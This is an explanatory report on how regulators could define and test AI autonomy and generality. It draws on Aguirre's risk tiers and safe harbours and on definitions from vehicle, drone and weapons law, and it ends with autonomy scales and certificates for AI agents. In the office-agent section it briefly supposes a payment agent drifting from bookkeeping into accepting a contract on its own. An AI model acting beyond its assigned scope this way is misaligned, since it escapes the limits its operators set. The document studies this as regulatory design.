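# Operational tests for autonomy and generality in AI regulation

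## What the law would have to measure

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that people use and control for their own tasks. Some proposals for AI regulation would leave tool AI legal but restrict or ban systems that are both highly autonomous and highly general. Autonomy here means the degree to which a system carries out many-step or consequential actions without human direction or intervention. Generality means the range of tasks a system can do or learn, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. To enforce such a rule, a regulator needs a way to determine whether it covers a given system, and the finding must be definite enough for a company to dispute.

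In late 2024, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called for government and industry to build tool AI instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's newsletter *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI* carried his call. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), turns the same idea into a regulatory scheme. It treats A-G-I as three separate properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Its strictest conditions apply to systems that are high in all three.

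### Why the proposals target a combination

Aguirre argues that only humans now have all three properties to a high degree, and that a machine that had them could replace people wholesale. He also argues that general systems are less predictable than narrow ones. A chess program may play a move that nobody foresaw, but it only plays chess, whereas a general system can surprise its makers in the kinds of things it does. He expects autonomous systems to be less predictable than passive ones, which mainly supply information and leave the user to act. He thinks competition makes this worse, because companies and armies will feel pressure to hand decisions to such systems if their rivals do.

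Aguirre worries least about systems with only one of the properties. *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of each: an auction-bidding bot for autonomy, a small language model for generality, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo for capability. Systems that combine two properties have wider uses and pose higher risk. A tool in this sense can still hurt people, and Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw, as opposed to a pet tiger. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a scheme for tiered access to AI, high autonomy also pushes a system toward a stricter tier, even when its measured capabilities alone would put it lower.

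### Aguirre's definitions and tiers

Aguirre calls a system strongly autonomous if it can, or "can easily be made to", perform many-step tasks or take complex actions that matter in the real world "without significant human oversight or intervention". His examples are autonomous vehicles, robots and financial trading bots. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and image classifiers do not qualify.

A model has strong generality if it has a wide scope of application, can perform tasks it was not deliberately and specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, as does MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several different games. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, does not, and neither do autonomous vehicles or image generators. A model has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general model,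 across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 and the voice assistant Siri do not.

A system's risk tier is then the number of strong properties it has, with one more tier for very large computations. A FLOP, the unit for measuring these computations, is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Several rows below mention a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use.

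| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | No strong property | None | None |
| RT-1 | One strong property | None | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Two strong properties | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three strong | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus specifications such as a non-removable kill switch |
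| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

Among Aguirre's examples, GPT-4 and AlphaFold fall in RT-1, for different reasons, and MuZero falls in RT-2. The self-driving car is harder to place because he lists it as autonomous and not general but leaves its intelligence open. A narrow system has to match experts only at what it does best, so a car that drives as well as an expert would be strong in both autonomy and intelligence. Its maker would then face registration and audit requirements that the maker of a car that drives less well would not.

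The table also shows that a system strong in all three properties faces heavy conditions, but only exceeding the compute cap triggers an outright ban. However, Aguirre applies RT-4 to any model that "also" exceeds the cap, which a lawyer could read as requiring the model to be strong in all three properties as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a shorter version of the same tiers from a month earlier, omits "also", so exceeding the cap is clearly enough for a ban in that version.

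The two texts also differ on what makes something a tool. The institute defines tool AI as AI that people can control, with assurance that matches its risk tier, so a developer who formally proved a system controllable could call it a tool even if it were strong in all three properties. Aguirre wants humans to be deeply involved in what the system does and to make the key decisions themselves. Where the system acts autonomously, he wants a guarantee that its scope of action is limited, stated as a probability with a reason to believe it.

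### The safe harbours

Aguirre pairs the tiers with a liability regime, which he thinks legislators could adopt before detailed technical standards exist. Developers and operators of highly general, capable and autonomous systems would face strict liability, so they would be liable for harm even if they were not at fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so an injured party could claim full damages from any firm involved, and the firms would divide the amount among themselves. Developers that showed they met a specified legal condition, called a safe harbour, would return to ordinary fault-based liability.

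Two of these harbours concern autonomy and generality directly. A "narrow" system has a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations, for which its makers specifically designed and trained it. Aguirre's example is a self-driving car. A "passive" system has very limited ability to take actions or perform complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement and control, "even under modest modification". His example is a highly capable general system that is largely incapable of independent action. Other harbours cover systems that are below human expert level at their intended tasks, guaranteed to be safe and controllable, or at least ten times below the compute caps.

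A system can lack a strong property and still not qualify for the corresponding harbour. *Engineering the future* notes that many designs lie between the totally narrow and the fully general. A system that handles all of a hospital's paperwork, from billing to drug orders, may be too limited to count as strongly general and too broad to count as narrow. Its generality would be weak in the tier table, but its developer could not claim the narrow harbour under the liability regime. The developer also bears the burden of proof when claiming a harbour for narrowness or passivity, and must prepare a safety case and win approval from an agency or an auditor credentialed by one. For the tiers, Aguirre does not settle who must show that a property is strong.

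### Models, systems and agents

Whether a system is autonomous depends partly on where one draws its boundary. A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, adjusted during training. A system is the model together with its software, tools, permissions and users. Many systems include a scaffold, which is software that lets the model plan, call tools, keep notes and act in repeated steps.

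An agent is a system that takes actions itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the legal power to halt such systems, defines an agentic AI system by its technical capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks autonomously with only limited human involvement, and distinguishes it from a chatbot by its direct access to tools such as code, browsers and file systems. The EU AI Act does not define "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) observes. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both an agent that needs confirmation for every action and one that needs none. The European Commission, quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), says that an agent will contain at least a general-purpose AI model, which the Act defines separately, and will count as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

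*Mind The Gap* (2026) compares a state-of-the-art language model that only generates text, which it describes as having no agency, with a smaller, older model that becomes highly agentic once someone runs it in a loop with permission to write to a database. "No agency" may be too strong, since people can act on text, but the comparison shows that a test of the model alone can rank the two in the wrong order. Generality depends heavily on training and so belongs largely to the model, while autonomy depends far more on the setup around it. Aguirre's definitions follow this division, perhaps unintentionally, by referring to "the system" for strong autonomy and "the model" for strong generality.

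GPT-4 is an awkward non-example because Aguirre himself writes that language models "can be made agents via wrappers", or simple scaffolds, which suggests that someone could easily have made GPT-4 autonomous. With a scaffold, GPT-4 could probably start long tasks but would seldom finish them. If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. In Aguirre's twenty-step example, a system needs about 97 per cent reliability per step to get the whole task right half the time. At 99 per cent reliability per step, it would get the whole task right about 82 per cent of the time. The same scaffold could therefore make one model strongly autonomous but not another, so a test of autonomy has to take account of both the model and the scaffold.

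### Words that still lack a test

"Significant human oversight" is the hardest phrase to apply. Suppose an agent books a business trip in thirty steps. Its user might approve every step, approve the plan once at the start, or merely watch a log with a stop button at hand. All of these are forms of oversight, but the definition doesn't specify which are significant. The word "able" adds another difficulty, because strong autonomy depends on what the system can do without oversight. A company that closely supervised its agent at every step could still own a strongly autonomous system. Yet in Aguirre's account, human involvement in actual use is a large part of what makes something a tool.

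The phrase "easily be made to" doesn't specify who would make the change or how much effort it could take. A hobbyist might connect one model to a free scaffold in an afternoon, while a laboratory might need months of retraining to get the same behaviour from another. "Modest modification", in the passive harbour, leaves the same questions open. The Future of Life Institute's version of the definition omits the "easily be made to" clause, so a developer who released a model without any scaffold could say that it performs no many-step tasks as delivered. Aguirre's version would let the regulator consider what a buyer would do with the model next.

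Applying a "limited scope of tasks" test requires a way to count tasks. Aguirre classes image generators as not general even though they can draw almost anything, presumably because they produce only one kind of output. He rejects some people's claim that language models are narrow because their training consists of one task, predicting words. He argues that predicting text well requires many different abilities. The count therefore depends on whether one counts outputs, training objectives or uses, and the definition does not specify which.

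Aguirre concedes that hard lines are more difficult to draw for AGI than for computation. He asks company consortia, working with nonprofits and government agencies, to develop standards that define the terms of the safe harbours. He wants definitions to be "as crisp as possible" for development that the law prohibits outright.

### The parts of a legal test

A legal threshold is the value or condition at which a duty or prohibition begins to apply. For a threshold to work, drafters must choose which property the rule concerns and, if that property can't be observed directly, which measurable proxy to use. They must also specify what is tested, how it is tested, where the cutoff falls and which body decides. Aguirre's compute cap includes nearly all of these elements, but his definition of strong autonomy includes far fewer.

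| Part of the test | Compute cap | Strong autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Capability and, through it, risk | Many-step or complex action without significant oversight |
| Proxy | Total FLOP in training; FLOP per second in operation | None |
| Object | A model and the computations that fed into it | A system, including what someone can easily turn it into |
| Procedure | Accounting under a technical standard, with good-faith estimates at first | A safety case, with its contents left to future standards |
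| Cutoff | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP per second | "Strong" |
| Deciding body | A national agency, later an international one as well | A national authority or, for a safe harbour, possibly a credentialed auditor |

Even a seemingly simple quantity like training compute, the total number of operations that go into making a model, can depend heavily on how it is counted. Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the model's output, including data preparation, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the work of other models that supplied training data, but excludes model runs that humans tried and discarded. Suppose a developer distills a large model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, using 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model on its outputs. The small model's training compute is 10²⁴ FLOP if only its own training counts, but 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about fifty times as much, by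 Aguirre's method.

Compute can be measured precisely, but Aguirre acknowledges that it is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A developer and an agency might agree on a model's exact FLOP total and learn little about what the model can do. The definition of strong autonomy names the property of interest directly, but two careful assessors could examine the same agent and disagree about whether it qualifies.

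### Two ways of being wrong

A test gives a false positive when it covers a system that lacks the property being tested for, and a false negative when it misses a system that has it. The compute cap would give a false positive if a laboratory used more than 10²⁷ FLOP on a model that only forecast the weather. It might give a false negative for a small, highly capable distilled model if an agency ignored the large model it was distilled from.

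A system can be harmful even when a test has classified it correctly. A narrow, passive system for expert virology could be very dangerous, but it would still be correct to classify it as narrow in a test of generality. Aguirre deals with such cases separately, suggesting that some especially risky uses should raise a system's tier whatever its other properties.

Moving the cutoff usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and nobody knows the rate of either until someone has checked the test against real cases. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), a proposal for tiered duties in a different area of AI law, acknowledges that its own tiers, without calibration, could burden low-risk practices and miss new forms of coercion. It describes its thresholds as provisional legal design, "not validated measurements".

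A rule that requires several properties at once compounds the errors of the individual tests. If separate tests for autonomy, generality and intelligence each detected 90 per cent of the systems that truly have the property, and their errors were independent, only about 73 per cent of the systems strong in all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would reach RT-3. Most of the rest would fall to RT-2, where the developer has to register before training but doesn't need approval of a safety plan. If each test also wrongly found the property in one in ten systems that lack it, about 8 per cent of the systems with exactly two strong properties would wrongly reach RT-3. Real errors would probably not be independent, since an assessor who gets poor performance out of a model on one test is likely to do so on the others.

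## How vehicle, drone and weapons rules define autonomy

Lawmakers and standards bodies have already defined autonomy for cars, drones and weapons. Most of these definitions are based on one specific human role rather than on phrases like "significant human oversight". Under British vehicle law, the test is whether someone is monitoring the drive; under EU drone law, whether the pilot can intervene; and under American weapons policy, whether an operator selected the target. These questions are narrower than how autonomous a machine is, and an assessor can usually answer them.

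### SAE's six levels of driving automation

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes the best-known scale of machine autonomy. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A system's level depends on which parts of driving it performs, who monitors the road, who takes over when something goes wrong, and in what conditions the system works.

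The standard starts from the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition, excludes strategic decisions about whether, when and where to travel from this task, so a car can reach the top level without choosing a destination.

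Levels 2 and 3 differ in whether the driver or the system monitors the road. A level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a level 2 system does both, but the driver has to watch the road at either level. *Levels of Automation*, from the industry association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives traffic jam assist as an example of level 2. The feature combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, and the driver must be prepared to take control at any time. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task, including monitoring, while it is switched on.

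Fallback is the response to a failure, or to the car leaving the conditions it can handle. A person can resume driving, or either the person or the system can bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop. The 2016 edition treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, since a system that drives well on a motorway may be unable to reach safety after a fault. A level 3 system may therefore prompt its user to take over. The user must be ready to respond but doesn't need to watch the road. A level 4 system performs the fallback itself.

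J3016 defines the operational design domain as "the specific conditions under which a given driving automation system" is meant to function, as quoted in ACT Research's *What is operational design domain*. A domain might consist of motorways in dry weather at speeds below 60 km/h. Only level 5 has no such limit. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* describes it as covering all the road and environmental conditions that a human driver could manage.

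| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring the road | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | User who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited |
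| 5: Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The levels describe how a manufacturer has divided the work between person and machine, not how well the machine drives. They apply to features rather than whole cars, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, because one car may have several features and any of them may be switched off or unavailable. EVKX adds that a level 2 feature does not become level 3 because the driver looks away. A manufacturer can therefore keep a very capable feature at level 2 by requiring the driver to supervise it, as Tesla has done.

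A higher level also does not always mean more danger. A level 4 shuttle that circles a campus at walking pace could well be safer than a level 2 car on a motorway. A regulator who applied the levels to AI would learn what the developer expects of the user, but would still need other evidence of what the system can do and how much harm it could cause.

### Britain's self-driving test

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a two-part test instead of levels. A vehicle travels autonomously if it is controlled by equipment, not an individual, and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A journey would still be autonomous if an employee watched a camera feed only to see whether passengers were comfortable, because the employee would not be watching in order to intervene in the driving. The test puts the threshold for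 autonomy roughly between SAE's levels 2 and 3.

To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature that its designers intend to let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A vehicle can pass the test for only some locations and circumstances, so its authorisation still includes a version of the operational design domain.

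Once the government authorises a vehicle, a company called the "authorised self-driving entity" becomes legally responsible for how it drives. Some features require a "user-in-charge", who may stop watching the road but must respond to a demand to take over. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for most offences arising from how the vehicle drives itself. A licensed operator oversees journeys without a user-in-charge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme as certification for vehicles and operators, with what is effectively a driving test for the vehicle.

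British carmakers have a reason to cooperate with this test, because they have to prove that a car can drive itself if they want its owner to be allowed to read a book on the motorway. Under Aguirre's safe harbours, a developer gains by proving that its system is passive, so it would have a reason to understate what the system can do alone. A definition of autonomy may work much less well when companies want to avoid meeting it.

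The Act also has little practical record. It became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and to bring forward small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. On that timetable, assessors will not apply the self-driving test to ordinary private cars before 2027, and courts will be able to interpret "with a view to immediate intervention" only after that.

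### When a drone flight is autonomous

EU Regulation 2019/947, which governs the use of drones, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes this from an automatic operation, in which the drone follows a programmed route but the pilot can intervene at any time. Losing the radio link does not make a flight autonomous, nor does an emergency procedure that briefly takes control away from the pilot.

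EU law puts low-risk drone flights in an "open" category, which needs no prior authorisation if the drone weighs less than 25 kg, stays low and meets other conditions. EASA permits automatic flights in this category but not autonomous ones. Autonomous flights belong in the "specific" category, where the operator normally has to assess the risks and obtain an authorisation, or in the "certified" category, which has requirements closer to those for crewed aircraft.

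The definition applies to an operation, so the same aircraft can fly automatically one day and autonomously the next. It also depends on whether the pilot can intervene, not on whether the pilot is paying attention. A separate law, the EU's basic aviation regulation, makes the remote pilot of an automatic flight responsible for monitoring its course and remaining able to change it. A pilot who falls asleep breaches that duty, but the flight stays automatic. The definition is fairly easy to test, because an inspector can send a command in mid-flight and see whether the drone changes course.

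### Who selects the target

The 2023 edition of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon meets this definition even if an operator supervises it and can override it. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships.

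The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June 2026, uses very similar wording. It separately defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" single targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile can qualify, although nobody guides it after launch, because a person chose what it would hit. The two definitions overlap because the autonomous category depends on what a weapon can do and the semi-autonomous one on what its makers intend. A missile that could pick its own targets but is meant to hit only those an operator has selected would arguably satisfy both.

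Countries have worked for more than a decade on a similar definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that many military drones are not autonomous weapons, since a remote operator may make all the targeting decisions, and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

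From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its *Rolling text* of December 2025 describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human set the parameters of the target. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair added this point to address the concern that "identify" would narrow the definition. Each added verb gives a manufacturer another task that it can say a human performs when it argues that a weapon isn't autonomous.

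The chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained the near-final wording on the last day of the talks in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition. The group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's design purpose or primary function. He also said that people planning an attack have selected the targets if they have picked out a particular enemy formation. When they name only a category and the system decides which objects within it to strike, the system has made the selection and falls within the definition.

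### The dispute over meaningful human control

A definition determines which weapons the rules cover. Countries have found it harder to agree on how much control a person must keep over those weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without "meaningful human control" over it, and that such control requires users to have a functional understanding of the system. The American directive calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer could exercise that judgment hours before a strike, when deciding where and when to activate the weapon.

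The experts' drafts used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists questions put to delegates about the phrase, including whether it allowed indirect control, exercised before the system selects a target. By September 2026, the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, included a side event about the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

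Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for the word "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". If the United Nations' automatic transcript is accurate, Türkiye's delegate referred on the last day to the text's "control and human judgment", where "human" applies only to judgment. The delegate added that Türkiye did not read these references as requiring constant direct human control. In another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate accepts that human control is important but says states should decide its forms and methods for themselves.

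Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on a planned US Senate bill that would direct the Pentagon to keep human oversight and a manual override only until AI systems reach "a reliability threshold". Under the British and EU definitions, a drone is operating autonomously if no pilot can intervene, however reliable it is.

The December draft was more concrete about what control involves. It listed limits on the types of targets, an operation's duration and geographical scope, and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out on its own. Under the draft, a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged countries in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep this level of detail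 and to retain requirements for predictability and reliability.

The experts adopted a report by consensus overnight on 4–5 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it "significantly watered down". The final version still defines autonomous weapons and requires human control and judgment, but it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, the properties an engineer could most easily have tested. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described the text as non-binding and reported that the United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

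The treaty's review conference then met to decide what to do with the report, and ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. But the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The experts' definition therefore has no binding force and may change before 2028.

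### Applying the definitions to an office agent

Suppose a company uses a software agent to read supplier invoices, match them to purchase orders and pay them. Applying the three definitions means treating running the payment process as driving or flying, and choosing and paying an invoice as selecting and engaging a target. The table shows how each definition would then classify four ways of running the agent.

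| Arrangement | Is anyone monitoring? (UK vehicles) | Can anyone intervene? (EU drones) | Who selects? (US weapons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves each payment before the agent sends it | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| The agent pays any invoice that matches an order, while a clerk watches and can stop it | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| The agent does the same overnight; nobody watches, but a manager on call can stop it | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
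| A clerk picks twelve invoices; the agent pays them overnight, and nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |

No definition is the strictest in every case. The weapons definition covers a closely watched agent that the vehicle and drone definitions leave out. But it leaves out the agent in the last row because the clerk chose every payment in advance, even though nobody can watch or stop that agent. A regulator who borrowed one of these definitions would also be deciding which of these arrangements to worry about.

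Each definition would also be hard to apply to software, for a different reason. The British definition depends on what a person is doing and why. A company can show that a clerk had a live log open, but it can't easily show that the clerk was ready to intervene. People who supervise reliable automation also tend to stop paying close attention.

The drone definition is simpler to check, but a company could easily meet its test for human intervention by adding a stop button. If the agent sends 400 payments a minute and the clerk needs ten seconds to notice an error and press the button, about 67 more payments will go out before the run stops. A drone pilot usually has time to change the aircraft's course, so the EU definition does not specify how quickly an intervention must take effect, but a version for software agents would have to.

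To apply the weapons definition to office agents, a regulator must first decide which acts count. Military rules focus more on the use of force than on functions such as navigation. An office agent could do serious damage by paying money, deleting records, signing contracts or sending confidential files. If the rule covered only payments, a company could have a clerk approve every payment while the agent agreed to new prices by email. A list of consequential acts would help, and so would In den Bosch's distinction between a particular group and a category. Under that distinction, a clerk who chooses twelve invoices has selected them, but a clerk who tells the agent to pay any invoice that matches an order has left the selection to the agent.

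The answers in the table also depend on judging the agent as the company runs it. A regulator who followed the UN experts or Aguirre would look at what the system can do, and might count the agent as autonomous in every row because someone could switch off the approval step. The EU drone definition applies to an operation, so a regulator using it would have to judge each way of using the agent separately.

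Under both the vehicle and weapons rules, a machine can be autonomous even if a human gave it its goal. A passenger chooses the destination of a level 5 car, and an operator may set the target parameters of an autonomous weapon. Reed and colleagues make the same distinction for AI agents. The user has "goal autonomy", while the agent has "solution autonomy", the freedom to decide how to reach the goal. A company could not show that its agent was a tool just by pointing out that a customer wrote the instructions.

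### Operating domains for open-ended tasks

The operational design domain is an attractive model for AI rules because it allows a high degree of autonomy within limits. It works for cars because driving is a single task that varies mainly with its surroundings. Engineers can describe those surroundings by road type, weather, speed and time of day, and the car can often use its sensors and maps to detect when it is about to leave the domain. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators of self-driving vehicles rely on testing and certification specific to driving, and that it is hard to draw general conclusions from such rules. They describe agentic AI, by contrast, as a general-purpose technology that companies customise for particular uses.

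An office agent has no comparable boundary to detect. Suppose the payment agent finds that an invoice is higher than the order. It writes to the supplier, receives an offer of a discount for a longer contract, and accepts. Each step is a sensible response to the one before, but the agent has moved from bookkeeping to negotiating contracts. Agents can also add new tools or bring in other AI systems to help, which changes what they can do mid-task. Reed and colleagues borrow the term "runtime behavioural drift" from *AI Agents Under EU Law* to describe how an agent's behaviour shifts as its interactions accumulate.

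Fallback is also difficult to transfer from cars to AI agents. A car in trouble can usually pull over and stop. An agent that stops halfway through a payroll run may leave some employees unpaid, and one that stops while moving a database may leave both copies unusable. For many office tasks, someone would have to design a safe stopping point in advance, but nobody knows beforehand all the tasks an open-ended agent will perform.

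A written list of permitted domains could still be useful if it described things that software can check. The December 2025 weapons draft limits types of targets, duration, area and number of attacks. A company could similarly list the types of payee, the hours of operation, the computer systems the agent may reach and the maximum number of payments. Following the same draft, the agent should not be able to rewrite the list, and a significant change to the system should trigger a new review. An inspector could then compare the list with the agent's records and find a breach even where no harm had occurred.

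The wording of the list's entries would matter. The Red Cross wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships, and to exclude objects that are military only because of their current use. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, which a weapon might strike after the bus has returned to ordinary service. In an office, an entry such as "suppliers on the approved register" is similarly stable, and a program can check it before every payment. An entry such as "routine payments" would require the agent to judge each case, which is the kind of decision the list was supposed to limit.

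Such a list could also support a developer's claim to Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow systems, since it would state in advance what the system is for. It could not establish the claim alone, because a company could list only one task for a highly general model. To detect that generality, a regulator would have to test the model on tasks that are not on the list.

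## Scales of autonomy for AI agents

The definitions for cars, drones and weapons each concern a machine with one main job. Researchers have also written scales of autonomy for AI agents, whatever their job. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that companies build for internal use, traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely.

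In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find that some of the newer scales rate the user's role, some the AI's role, and some how much of the work the AI can do alone. A law that applied to "level 4 and above" would have to specify a scale, because the same agent can be at level 2 on one and level 4 on another.

### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without the user's involvement. The paper names each of its five levels after the user's role. It illustrates them with a single agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same, and whose user always asks for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release.

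| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can do | The agent's work on the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | Direct all the work; the agent acts only on command or after approval | Suggests search terms and summarises reports the user has opened |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks, take over at any time | Reads reports while the user analyses data |
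| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over | Proposes a plan, revises it and asks which literature to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | Supply passwords, resolve blockages, sign off consequential actions | Chooses the data itself and asks for a key to an analysis tool |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch | Delivers a finished report |

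Only the design changes from one row to the next. Feng and colleagues use this to support their main claim, that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and can do so separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent can run alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

Usage data from Anthropic fit this claim. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest runs of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably do not explain all of it. The separation has a limit, though. A developer can make any agent ask for permission more often, but an unreliable agent that stops asking will mostly fail more.

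Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in their examples depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. A high autonomy rating, like a high SAE level, would therefore be a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do.

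The word "user" also poses a problem for a law about human direction, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A level 1 agent could take every order from a program, with no person involved. A law that borrowed the scale would need to replace "user" with "human", or rate the whole group of agents together.

### Autonomy certificates

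Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (such as its model, prompts and tools) and the environment it works in. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", the counterpart of a safety case, to show that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it, though renewal might be faster after a minor update.

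This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Aguirre's safe harbour for passive systems does. A level 1 certificate could help show that a system qualifies for that safe harbour, but it would not be sufficient, because the safe harbour also takes modest modifications into account and a certificate covers only the configuration the developer submitted.

Feng and colleagues also sketch a test they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5. If it falls short, a standby user gives the kind of help that belongs to level 4, such as approvals, then the kind for level 3, and so on until the agent passes. The level depends partly on the pass mark. An agent that completes 70 per cent of the tasks alone and 85 per cent with approvals is at level 4 if the pass mark is 80 per cent, but at level 5 if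 it is 65 per cent.

The assisted evaluation fits poorly with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. Suppose an agent never consults anyone and fails half its tasks. Its design puts it at level 5, since no user is involved. The assisted evaluation would put it lower because it needs help to pass, yet a regulator might worry about it more than about an agent that works alone and succeeds. A regulator could avoid this problem by recording how much user involvement the agent's design requires and testing its performance separately.

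### Levels based on the AI's role or abilities

Morris and colleagues (2023), whose scale Lassiter and Bent reproduce, name their levels after the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Feng and colleagues also use "consultant" and "collaborator", but with different meanings. Morris's level 2 "consultant" is an AI that does substantial work only when a person calls on it, while Feng's level 3 "consultant" is a person whom the agent asks for advice. "Collaborator" is level 3 on Morris's scale and level 2 on Feng's.

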